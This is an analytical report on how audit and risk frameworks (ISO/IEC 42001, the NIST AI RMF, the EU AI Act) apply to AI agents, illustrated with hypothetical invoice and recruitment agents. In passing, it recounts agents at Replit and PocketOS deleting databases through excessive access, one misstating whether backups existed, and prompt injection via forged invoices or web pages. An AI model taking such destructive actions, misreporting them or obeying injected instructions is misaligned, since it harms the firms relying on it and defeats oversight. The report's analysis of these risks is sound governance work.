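An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside auditor found a working process for noticing and treating AI risks. That has some value, because a vendor with nobody responsible for risk is unlikely to fix a dangerous permission. But the certificate includes no test results, whereas a Type 2 SOC 2 report lists the auditor's tests of the controls. The certificate may also not cover the invoice agent, since its scope can be limited to one department or product. The firm should read the scope statement and ask for the statement of applicability, which vendors don't always share.

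A company can follow a good process and still have a system that behaves badly. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) uses published results for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023, to show how to measure behaviour. Testers put an email address into the model's context and tried to make the model reveal it. The model never did so when they simply asked, but it did in 51% of trials after they showed it one example of a model disclosing an address, and in 84% after three examples. A company's impact assessment procedure could meet ISO/IEC 42001 whichever of these figures applied to its system. For the invoice agent, the corresponding figure would be the share of forged invoices it pays in tests with increasingly convincing forgeries.

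ISO does not appear to have published a standard specifically for agents. Its 2022 AI vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an "AI agent" as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. That definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, so it is little help to an auditor reviewing tool permissions or delegated tasks.

### The Eticas mapping

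Eticas, an AI audit firm, tried to measure how well existing frameworks cover the risks its auditors test for. Galdon Clavell and colleagues published the results in July 2026. Their taxonomy has 70 narrow risks in ten categories, which the firm's auditors compared by hand with 18 laws, standards and lists of risks. For eight categories, the published table shows whether each framework has at least one close or exact match, only a weaker match, or none.

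Five of the 18 frameworks have a close match for agentic AI, compared with twelve for bias and fairness. The five include a Cloud Security Alliance profile for agents, a list of the top ten agent risks from the software security group OWASP, and AIUC-1. Two others, the EU AI Act and the NIST framework, have a weaker match. The remaining eleven have none, including ISO/IEC 42001, although it has close matches in six of the other seven categories.

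Environmental impact has only four close matches, fewer than agentic AI. A low count therefore doesn't by itself show that agents arrived too fast for standards writers, which is how Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain the gap. Their table also contradicts their claim that every framework with direct coverage dates from 2025 or later, because it gives a close match to AIR 2024, a list of risks compiled that year from regulations and company policies.

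A more serious difficulty is that, when comparing risks with management controls, the auditors count ISO/IEC 42001's requirement for an impact assessment as a close match for discrimination but find no match for agentic AI, even though the requirement also applies to organisations that run agents. The standard's guidance on impact assessment mentions fairness by name, which may explain the difference. If so, the empty cell means that the standard doesn't name the risks of agents, and an auditor could still apply its general requirements to them. Eticas also sells audits that fill such gaps, as the paper discloses, and calls the mapping tentative. The finding is still credible for ISO/IEC 42001, since Gekker and colleagues independently reached a similar view of the ISO guidance.

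### Bounded decisions

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that the problem is more basic than missing vocabulary, because an audit record assumes a bounded decision event. In such an event, a model or a set of rules turns inputs into an output, and one record can capture the whole process. When agents delegate work to other agents, the result comes from a branching chain of smaller decisions, and no single record contains the decision that an auditor wants to examine.

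Suppose the invoice agent gives step 5 to a research agent, which asks a third agent to translate a foreign web page. The research agent returns the word "confirmed". Solozobov identifies three breaks that would occur here:

- **Decision diffusion:** nobody can point to the moment at which the system decided to trust the account, because each agent decided part of it.
- **Evidence fragmentation:** each agent keeps its own log in its own format, perhaps without a shared case number, and may discard its working context when it finishes.
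- **Responsibility ambiguity:** the main agent could make the payment but never saw the web page, while the research agent saw the page but may not have known that a payment depended on it.

Solozobov lists six things that a record should contain: the context of the decision, its logic, the boundary or threshold that applied, indicators of its quality, any override by someone with authority, and reliable timing. Solozobov then scores each type of system by how many of these it produces without extra logging. Fixed rules produce five, systems that combine rules with machine learning produce three, machine learning with a human reviewer produces one, and multi-agent systems produce none.

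Additional logging could partly supply the context and timing even for multi-agent systems, so the zero is less absolute than it sounds. The score also doesn't apply to simpler single agents with tightly limited actions, so the invoice agent might do better if it worked alone. The ranking is plausible, but the exact scores deserve little weight because one person designed the scheme and rated all 24 combinations of system and property without testing any real system.

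Solozobov proposes that each agent record the task it received, its authority to act, the constraints it checked and what it delegated, with identifiers that link all the records. This would partly cover four of the six properties. It would not cover the logic or the decision boundary, because nobody can read them from a language model. The proposal also fails when an agent calls another company's closed model, since the customer can't make that company reveal more. Most firms that rent agents are in this position. The same fragmentation would make record-keeping duties in EU law harder to meet.

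Better records wouldn't necessarily have helped anyone catch the $4,000 payment either. In Solozobov's example from conventional fraud detection, out-of-date information lowers a transaction's risk score from 0.85 to 0.62, and the system lets the transaction through. The record accurately shows what the system received, but it looks just like the record of a harmless transaction, so somebody has to compare it with information from another source to see the mistake.

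### Meeting general criteria with agent-specific controls

Many auditors would reply that the criteria are general on purpose. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026), a paper by an employee of the accounting firm PwC, says that frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 describe what an organisation should govern and deliberately leave open how. Baker Tilly similarly fits AI controls into the existing processing integrity criteria. These controls include error logs, procedures for correcting mistakes and continuous monitoring of a model's accuracy and unusual behaviour. On this view, the vendor needs better controls and the auditor needs to know what to look for, but neither has to wait for new criteria.

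The invoice agent shows that this can work. The controls below are illustrations, and each would give an auditor something to test.

| Criterion | Control for the invoice agent | What the auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | No payment to a new account until a person has confirmed it | Attempts to break the rule in a test copy |
| Inputs | An employee phones the supplier on a number already on file | Phone records for each changed account |
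| Processing | Every combination of model, instructions and tools has a version number | Whether each payment can be traced to a version |
| Outputs | An employee compares payments with suppliers' statements | Differences found, and how quickly staff resolved them |
| Storage | The payment and email systems keep logs that the agent can't edit | Whether those logs agree with the agent's own |

Version numbers solve a problem specific to reports that cover a period. If the vendor changed the agent's instructions twenty times in a year, a test from January may be poor evidence about the agent that ran in November. Quessadda-Vial proposes treating models, prompts, tools and workflows as separate items with fixed versions and recorded dependencies, so that when one changes, everything that relies on it is flagged. The paper includes working software for three common agent-building kits. Its tests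 show that the software can represent agents built with each kit consistently, but not that agents managed this way make fewer mistakes.

The reply also answers part of Solozobov's argument. Accountants check a clerk's payments by comparing records that different people keep, without being able to inspect the clerk's reasoning. They can check an agent whose reasoning is hidden in the same way, provided that the correct result is clear and somebody outside the agent holds the evidence. Supplier payments meet both conditions. Market research may meet neither, so the missing record of how an agent reached its conclusions matters much more there.

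However, if the criteria are loose enough for these five controls to meet them, a vendor with none of the five may meet them too. Two vendors can both have clean SOC 2 reports even if only one makes the phone call. Until the criteria become more specific, the customer has to ask for such controls by name, write them into the contract and look for the auditor's tests of them in the report.

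## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, less than two months after the launch of ChatGPT. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still describes it as voluntary. SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates depend on outside auditors, but NIST issues no certificate for its framework, and no authority checks whether firms that claim to use it do so. The framework is free and written for any industry, so a firm that rents an invoice agent could use it to choose questions for the vendor.

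The framework's text covers more than systems that return an answer, although some critics consider it suitable only for those. The more serious problem for agents is that NIST leaves each organisation to find its own measurements, and some of the measurements an agent needs have no agreed form.

### What version 1.0 contains

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that can, for given objectives, generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It also adapts an OECD scheme that describes AI systems along several dimensions. Three of these, "data and input", "AI model" and "task and output", together describe the processing-service model. The others cover the context in which people use the system, and the people and planet it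 affects.

NIST describes a trustworthy AI system by seven characteristics. The system has to work reliably, avoid endangering people, property or the environment, and withstand attacks and faults. It should also protect privacy and manage harmful bias. People should be able to understand how it works and what its results mean, and the organisation should be open about the system and accountable for what it does. Organisations have to trade these characteristics off against each other, and NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement.

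The practical part of the framework is the Core. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets it out as 72 short statements of what an organisation should have achieved, grouped under four functions. The last column gives illustrative examples for the invoice agent.

| Function | What the organisation does | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and a culture for managing AI risk | 19 | Names the employee who answers for the agent's payments |
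| Map | Describes the system, its setting and its possible effects | 18 | Lists everything the agent can change |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system for the risks it has mapped | 22 | Counts wrong payments, both in tests and in use |
| Manage | Decides which risks to treat and prepares for failures | 13 | Decides who can stop the agent, and how |

Govern applies across the other three functions. NIST says the Core is not a checklist. It expects most organisations to start with Map and continue to Measure or Manage, but they may work in any order and choose only the items that suit them.

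NIST does not say how much risk is acceptable. It says an organisation should follow any limits that the law or its industry already sets, and otherwise define reasonable ones itself. The closest it comes to a prohibition is saying that when a system poses unacceptable risk, for example where severe harm is already occurring, the organisation should safely stop developing and using it until it can manage the risk.

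### The items that bear most on agents

Under MAP 2.2, an organisation documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output. The wording implies that the system produces output and a person then acts on it. A firm could satisfy the item by describing only the Friday summary, which an employee reads, and leaving out the supplier record, the payment and the letter. The item is much more useful if the firm lists all four, because it then has to state that nobody sees the record, the payment or the letter before they take effect.

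The part about knowledge limits needs no adapting. A note that Replit's agent could not see the company's documentation on backups would have given its user reason to check elsewhere whether the data could be recovered.

Under MAP 3.5, an organisation should define, assess and document its process for human oversight. For agents, assessment matters most. Anthropic's testers had a clear approval process and still missed most of the planted dangerous commands, a failure that the documentation would not have revealed. NIST anticipated this problem in an appendix, where it called for more study of whether people have the power and the incentive to challenge an AI system. It also suggested collecting data on how often people overrule systems in actual use, and why. Anthropic has since published some of this data, and a firm can easily gather its own by counting the payments its employee rejects.

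Under MANAGE 2.4, the organisation should have a way to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and people who know that this is their job. This is simple for a credit score, because loan officers can go back to the previous one. Stopping the invoice agent between steps 6 and 7 leaves a new bank account in the supplier's record and no payment in the queue. If that account belongs to a criminal, the clerk who takes over will send the money there. The stopping procedure therefore has to include a review of the agent's recent changes, preferably using the accounting system's own records.

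MANAGE 2.4 also doesn't specify how quickly an organisation must be able to stop a system. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person with a stop button to intervene. MEASURE 2.6 partly covers this by including response times to failures among its safety metrics, but organisations have to connect those metrics to MANAGE 2.4 themselves.

MANAGE 4.1, on monitoring after deployment, needs the least adapting. The monitoring plan should cover feedback from users and others, appeal and override, incident response, recovery, decommissioning and change management. An unpaid supplier may well be the first to notice a problem. Suppliers will naturally complain to the address they send invoices to, which the agent reads, so the firm should give them another address that a person reads. Change management would include the vendor's updates to the agent's instructions and tools,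 and MANAGE 3.2 separately calls for monitoring the pre-trained models a system depends on.

Under MANAGE 2.1, the organisation should consider alternatives that do not use AI. An employee can confirm a new bank account by phone in a few minutes, and few suppliers change banks in any given week, so the firm may decide that the agent should never do step 6.

None of the 72 items mentions a system's permissions, credentials or memory. The omission is understandable in a text from January 2023, and a careful reader could put permissions under MAP 4.2, which covers internal controls for a system's components. But excessive access was central to both the Replit and PocketOS deletions, and a firm with no experience of agents could work through the whole Core without checking what its agent's login allows.

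Some of NIST's advice on priorities is also outdated. NIST says that systems may deserve lower priority at first if they interact only with other computer systems and their training data is not sensitive. Strictly, an agent built on a large language model would rarely qualify, since its training data usually includes personal information, and NIST adds that systems that do not face people can still affect them. But a sub-agent that only updates records and queues payments can lose more money than a chatbot, even though it never deals with a person. The OCC's approach of ranking systems by what they have authority to do is a better guide.

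### What the generative AI profile added

A NIST "profile" applies the framework to one technology or sector. NIST published a profile for generative AI on 26 July 2024. It filled a gap that NIST had acknowledged in 2023, when it listed the risks of generative AI among those that earlier frameworks could not deal with.

NIST's profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and links more than 200 suggested actions to items in the Core. Several of these risks matter for agents. One is confabulation, when a model confidently states something false, as Replit's agent did about the backups. Another, "human-AI configuration", includes people relying too much on a system. A third concerns components from other companies that an organisation cannot properly trace or check, such as the language model that the invoice agent's vendor rents.

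Under information security, NIST covers indirect prompt injection, which reaches a system through material it retrieves. This is the most useful addition for the invoice agent because it would lead a firm to ask what the agent does with a supplier's email or a web page.

Most of the twelve risks, however, concern the content a model produces, including false, abusive or infringing material. None is specifically about the actions a system takes by itself through its tools. An organisation that applied the profile carefully would know to check the letter at step 8 for invented facts, but would have less guidance on whether the agent should be able to send it.

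### Outputs and paths

Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego argue in *Mind the Gap* that the framework is "structurally inadequate" for auditing agents. They say that NIST treats autonomy as a sliding scale, whereas agents differ from other AI in how they are built, because they run in a loop and act through tools. They also argue that what NIST calls test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) cannot reliably validate an agent. TEVV traditionally measures the accuracy of a fixed output against a known answer, they say, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs and may choose different ones next time.

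NIST's definitions for testing AI systems do not require a known correct answer. NIST uses an ISO standard's definition of validation, which is confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific use. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Robustness extends to uses that nobody anticipated at the start. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) continues after a system goes into use, when it includes monitoring, tracking incidents and detecting "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that appears only in operation.

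A requirement can hold or fail on any path the agent takes. Suppose the firm requires an employee to confirm a new account by phone before any payment goes to it. A tester can give the agent a forged invoice and check only whether money would have moved, regardless of how many websites the agent consulted first. Because the agent can take many paths, the firm needs more tests to be confident that the requirement holds. The firm can avoid much of that testing if its payment system blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts, because the tester then has to examine only the block, which works the same way every time.

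Autonomy comes in degrees once a language model has tools and a loop, so the objection to a sliding scale is only half right. Osmond and Jego are correct that a model without tools cannot pay anybody, however advanced it is. But the invoice agent has tools, and it could stop for approval before every action, before three of the nine, or never. Its construction would be practically the same in each case, but the risk would be very different. NIST's description of arrangements from "fully autonomous to fully manual" fits this well.

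Osmond and Jego's criticism of the vocabulary is stronger. MAP 2.2 and MEASURE 2.9 both refer to a system's output, and NIST defines accuracy as closeness to a true value, which the path an agent takes does not have. If the agent pays the right supplier the right amount but pastes an email from Maria Keller into a free translation website on the way, a firm that measures only results will count the invoice as a success. The firm also needs requirements for the path, such as the list of permitted services that the AEPD recommends. Such lists suit invoices much better than open-ended research, and Osmond and Jego have a good point about the latter.

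NIST could also reply that it sets outcomes and leaves the methods to others, since it listed "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" among the framework's intended attributes from the beginning. The framework prescribes no tests, so it can't be faulted for prescribing the wrong ones, but firms still need guidance on how to test an agent. The milder criticism from Gekker and colleagues, that the framework is a strong foundation but not specific enough about agents, is therefore more accurate than the claim that its structure is wrong.

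### Risks without an agreed measure

*AGENTSAFE* (2025), which proposes its own governance framework, argues that NIST's Map, Measure and Manage functions lack working metrics for safe tool use, resistance to prompt injection and collusion between agents. That is true, and NIST acknowledged the wider measurement problem in version 1.0 of its framework, which lists the lack of consensus on reliable measurement methods among the main difficulties of managing AI risk. Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations should document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and under MEASURE 3.2 they should consider ways of tracking risks for which no metric exists yet.

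A firm could therefore follow the framework by documenting that it cannot measure how often its invoice agent would obey a criminal's instructions. This record helps the manager who has to approve the agent, but it does not make a wrong payment less likely. The firm would have to devise its own measures for the risks of compounding error, delegation and reversibility.

#### Compounding error

In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers see the risks of their own agents, 19 of 35 participants said agents make the inaccuracy of language models worse, with errors compounding over many turns. The study compared the developers' concerns with the AI Risk Atlas, a published catalogue of AI risks. It found ten risks of agents, three of which the atlas did not fully capture: breaking rules about permitted actions, compounding errors and compounding delays.

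NIST's definition of reliability can cover compounding error if the firm applies it to the whole invoice, but the Core contains no instruction to do so. The firm might instead test each of the nine steps separately, with a pass mark of 98%, and approve an agent that just passes every test. If errors are independent, the chance of a faultless invoice is then 0.98^9, or about 0.83, and roughly 33 of the 200 invoices each week would contain an error. Testing complete invoices would reveal this error rate, which a report of nine passes would not show.

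Even the complete-invoice figure counts a misfiled log entry and a payment to a criminal as one error each. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, so a firm using this definition should weight each error by its consequences. MAP 5.1 calls for estimates of the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, but the firm itself has to carry them through the nine steps, where a minor error at step 2 can cause a serious one at step 7.

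#### Delegation

If the invoice agent delegates step 5 to a research agent that uses a translating agent, the firm has three systems to assess. The framework covers each system individually but has no item for information lost when one agent hands work to another. MEASURE 2.4 calls for monitoring the behaviour of a system "and its components", and MAP 4.2 covers controls for components from other companies.

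If the translating agent notices that the page names a different company and adds a warning, that warning must pass through two handovers to reach the agent that makes the payment. If each agent passes on such warnings 95% of the time, the payment agent receives about 90% of them. Testing each agent alone would show a rate of 95%. The firm could measure the loss by planting warnings in test cases and counting how many arrive. Version 1.0 of the framework also contains no model for the linked records that Solozobov proposes, and its items on roles and responsibilities are about people and teams.

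#### Reversibility

The Core mentions recovery in several places but does not call on organisations to identify which actions they can undo. For the invoice agent, this varies by step. Steps 1 to 4 change nothing that needs undoing.

| Step | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|
| 5. Looks for confirmation | No, if the agent has sent data to an outside service |
| 6. Updates the supplier record | Yes, but not the payments made to that account in the meantime |
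| 7. Schedules the payment | Yes, until the money leaves |
| 8. Writes to the supplier | No, the firm can only send a correction |
| 9. Logs the case | Yes, by adding a corrected entry |

One possible measure compares how long an action takes to become final with how long people take to notice a mistake. Suppose an agent schedules 40 payments a day, averaging $4,000, and a fault on Monday morning starts sending every payment to a wrong account. If payments leave at once and somebody notices after two working days, 80 payments worth $320,000 have gone. If each payment first waits one working day, 40 are still in the queue and the loss is $160,000. If nobody notices until the end of Friday, the same delay saves only 40 of the week's 200 payments.

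A delay therefore helps little unless somebody checks the queue before the delay ends. Under MANAGE 2.4 and MANAGE 4.1, a firm could document a stop mechanism, a recovery plan and a responsible employee, and still lose most of the week's money because the employee reads the summary only on Fridays. Comparing the two times would reveal this problem before the fault occurred.

### Profiles for agents

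Gekker and colleagues propose practical blueprints instead of a new government compliance standard for agents. The blueprints link the risks of agents to risk management functions organisations already use, such as assessment, control and monitoring. Gekker and colleagues argue for this approach because an agent's ability to plan and act over time creates risks that can change after deployment. A profile of the NIST framework suits such a blueprint because a firm can keep its existing policies and add to them.

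Outside groups have written profiles for agents without waiting for NIST. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published an *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026, which is organized around the framework's functions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has written another. Neither profile has NIST's authority, and a supplier that promises to follow "the NIST framework" has not promised to follow either. A customer who wants the extra detail should therefore name the profile in the contract.

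The Cloud Security Alliance's profile does seem to add detail on agentic AI, since it did better than NIST's own framework in that category of the mapping by Galdon Clavell and colleagues. The category covers autonomous actions, tool use, and failures that spread through networks of agents. One of their examples is an agent that has permission to delete data and interprets an instruction too broadly, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

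The additions that the invoice agent needs fit easily under NIST's four functions, which is further evidence that the framework's structure is sound but its detail is out of date. Under Govern, the firm would decide who may give the agent a new permission. Under Map, it would list the agent's tools, logins and stored memories, and the largest loss each could cause. Measure would include tests of complete invoices and of warnings passed between agents. Manage would include withdrawing the agent's logins as well as switching it off, because another program can still use a login that remains valid.

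A profile that fits agents into the existing headings would add new items, but version 1.0 lets an organisation choose which items to adopt. A firm under pressure to launch could adopt the new items on documentation and leave out the ones on permissions, which cost more. Only a customer, a regulator or a court could require it to adopt both.

### NIST's own work on agents

NIST itself has approached agents mainly through security. In January 2026 it issued a request for information on the security of AI agents, and in February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which also aims to help agents from different companies work together. A request for information only gathers evidence, and standards usually take years, so neither gave firms much to apply in 2026.

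The work closest to usable instructions is a planned set of security control overlays. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems, and an overlay selects and adjusts controls from it for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
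- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

NIST published the concept paper on 14 August 2025. When it last updated the project's page, on 20 October 2026, both overlays for agents were still proposals. The only draft listed there is an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January 2026. NIST began with the kind of system that best fits the processing-service model. This is a sensible way to develop a method, since a fraud score is much easier to describe than an agent, but users of agents have been waiting for more than a year.

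Finished overlays could help those users more than anything in the framework's Core. The catalogue already includes the principle of least privilege, under which an account gets only the permissions its task requires. An overlay for single agents could explain how this applies to a program that chooses its own next step. If PocketOS and its hosting company had applied the principle to keys, the key the agent found would have let it manage only web domains.

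The overlays will also have limits. NIST intends them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, the traditional aims of computer security. An invoice agent can have the right permissions, stay within them and still accept a criminal's web page as proof of a supplier's new bank account. Access restrictions can cap the loss, but the firm has to decide in its own supplier payment procedures whether the agent should accept a web page as proof.

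Other NIST work from autumn 2026 deals directly with agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), part of a series, sets out design principles for agents' identities. NIST (2026) also invited comments until 18 December on a draft classification of attacks on agents. The definitions have also changed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can take in information and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". The 2023 definition named only predictions, recommendations and decisions as examples of what a system produces. The newer definition more clearly covers actions such as those involving the supplier record and the payment.

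The framework has been under revision, partly for political reasons. NIST says the White House directed it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes have little to do with agents, but deleting all of GOVERN 3, the category on workforce diversity, would also remove GOVERN 3.2, which asks organisations to define people's roles in working with and overseeing AI systems. GOVERN 3.2 is one of the few items that require a firm to decide who supervises its agent.

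NIST had promised in version 1.0 to formally review the framework, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment.

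## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, unlike the NIST framework, is binding. It regulates AI much as EU law regulates toys and lifts. The maker shows that a product is fit for a stated use before selling it, and the buyer then follows the instructions. This approach works only if someone can state the use in advance, which is harder for an AI agent than for a toy or a lift.

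### Risk classes and intended purpose

The Act bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Systems that interact with people or generate content must meet transparency rules, and most other systems face hardly any requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies use to build chatbots and agents.

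Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must check under existing EU law. Others are high-risk because their intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), that list is exhaustive. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

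The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer.

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions or prepares for somebody else's assessment. The exemption never applies to profiling, the automated evaluation of people from their personal data. According to the European Commission, requiring a person to approve the results does not by itself exempt a system, because approval does not change the system's purpose.

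Classification can be difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. The study was done before the Act was final, and the Commission's examples should have made some of those cases easier to classify.

### Why the invoice agent is probably not high-risk

Paying suppliers is not on the list. Some listed uses involve evaluating people, but the invoice agent mostly checks companies, and the European Commission regards systems that assess only companies as outside those uses. The strict duties therefore probably do not apply to it. The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that interact with people, so Maria Keller may be entitled to know that a machine wrote the letter at step 8. The Act does not require anyone to check the bank account at step 6.

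The agents that deleted the Replit and PocketOS databases would probably have fallen outside the high-risk class too, since writing software isn't on the list. The OCC's framework for bank examiners gives much more weight than the Act does to what a system has authority to do. The EU's choice is defensible, because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company can protect its own money without the EU's help. But a manager who hears that an agent is "not high-risk" could easily conclude that it is safe.

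The invoice agent could become high-risk if its job changed slightly. The European Commission treats self-employed people as natural persons, and the examples in its *Employment* include tools that search for contractors or rank self-employed service providers. If the firm asked the agent to rank its freelance translators for the next job, using the invoices it had already processed, the agent would be close to one of those examples.

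Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, marketing also affects whether an agent is high-risk. If a provider presents an agent as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements suggest otherwise. An agent sold for "any office task" would therefore be high-risk from the start, even if every customer used it only for invoices. This interpretation is demanding, since almost any general office agent can sort job applications, which is a high-risk use. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

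### A recruitment agent in 30 steps

Suppose the firm needs an accounts clerk and rents a second agent that its vendor markets for recruitment. The agent finds 400 people, ranks them and writes to the top ten. Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, so this agent is high-risk. The table divides the task into 30 illustrative steps and shows how the Commission classifies a separate tool for each part.

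| Steps | What the agent does | A separate tool for this |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Turns the job description into search criteria | No matching example |
| 4–10 | Searches job boards, professional sites and the firm's CV database | High-risk |
| 11–14 | Organises the CVs in a database | Exempt |
| 15–17 | Confirms professional accreditations in official registers | Exempt |
| 18–22 | Scores and ranks the candidates | High-risk |
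| 23–25 | Writes to the top ten | Closest example, targeted job advertising, is high-risk |
| 26–29 | Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| 30 | Reports to the personnel department | No matching example |

The European Commission treats linked components as a single system when together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. A vendor therefore can't sell the 30 steps as several small tools and claim exemptions for as many as possible. A scheduling tool remains exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't influence how anyone assesses the candidates. This is the right approach for agents, because if the agent misreads the dates on a CV at step 12, the ranking at step 20 will be wrong even if the ranking component works well.

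The duties described below will apply to recruitment agents from 2 December 2027.

### Risk management (Article 9)

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand, and use data from customers to find risks it missed.

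Article 9 requires a provider to foresee risks, which it can do without predicting each step an agent takes. Osmond and Jego object in *Mind the Gap* that nobody can foresee an agent's intermediate actions. But a provider can foresee that some web pages will reveal a candidate's religion or pregnancy without knowing which page the agent will open at step 7. It can then block certain sites or remove such details before the ranking begins.

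The long path does make testing harder. Suppose equal numbers of equally qualified men and women could fill the post. The search finds 95 women for every 100 men, sorting the CVs lowers that ratio by 10%, and the ranking lowers it by another 10%. That leaves about 77 women for every 100 men (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90). If the provider required a ratio of at least 80 to 100 at each stage, a threshold borrowed from an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination, it would sell an agent that meets the threshold at every stage but misses it overall.

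Article 9 gives a provider good reason to test the whole task, because it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. It doesn't say what ratio is acceptable. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Gardhouse and colleagues make the related criticism that many tasks given to agents have no single correct answer. Two experienced recruiters could easily choose different top tens from the same 400 candidates. A provider can still measure whether the agent invents qualifications, or whether changing a candidate's name changes the score.

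### Logs (Article 12)

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers monitor the system after sale and deployers monitor it in use. The Act sets minimum contents for the records of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, but not for those of recruitment systems. These contents include when each use began and ended and who verified the results.

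A provider could therefore argue that recording the final scores is enough, although it would not be for a 30-step agent. Suppose Keller is among the 400 people and the agent drops her at step 13 because it mistakes a career break for retirement. She never receives a score, so she would not appear in a log of scores. To make the error traceable, the log needs to show what each tool call returned, whom the agent removed, which criterion it applied, and which versions of the model, instructions and tools were running. It should also record what the human overseer saw and decided.

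Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the vendor's agent hands the search to another company's agent, that company may control the record of which candidates were dropped, so the vendor should secure access to it by contract. The employer will also hold data about 390 people it never contacted, and data protection law gives it reason to minimise that data. A workable compromise would be to keep the criteria and a candidate number, and store the identities in a separate file.

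### Human oversight (Article 14)

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
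- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each step, or even the final result. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, human oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider either builds these measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to implement.

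Two checkpoints would provide most of the human oversight the recruitment agent needs, and interview scheduling needs hardly any. A recruiter should approve the search criteria after step 3, because one careless criterion can exclude hundreds of people before anyone sees their names. Someone should then review the results before step 23, while no candidate has yet heard from the firm. Reading all 400 profiles at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours, but reading the ten on the shortlist and a random 20 of the rejected would take one hour. If 5% of the rejections were wrong, the sample would have roughly a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them.

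Article 14 refers to the system's "output", and the obvious output is the shortlist. A system that showed only the shortlist might appear to comply, but the overseer also needs to see the rejected candidates. An overseer who sees only ten good candidates has nothing to override and cannot notice unexpected performance in the search.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 rests on assumptions that do not always hold for agents. People may not be able to follow an agent's actions in real time, an emergency stop works only if somebody has foreseen what should trigger it, and some actions have no earlier safe state to return to. They are right about many agents, but a provider can avoid some of these problems through design. If the recruitment agent sends each message as soon as it has written it, stopping it at step 24 may leave four people with invitations and six without. The provider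 can prevent this by having the agent hold all ten messages for approval.

A checkpoint also works only if the reviewer is paying attention, and a recruiter approving the twentieth shortlist of the day may be no more alert than Anthropic's testers were.

### When the agent changes (Article 25)

A company that did not develop an AI system can become its provider under Article 25 by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law firm blog post, warns that using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can be enough. The table applies these rules and the Commission's draft guidelines to the two agents.

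| What happens | Who is probably the provider |
|---|---|
| The firm uses the recruitment agent as its vendor intended | The vendor |
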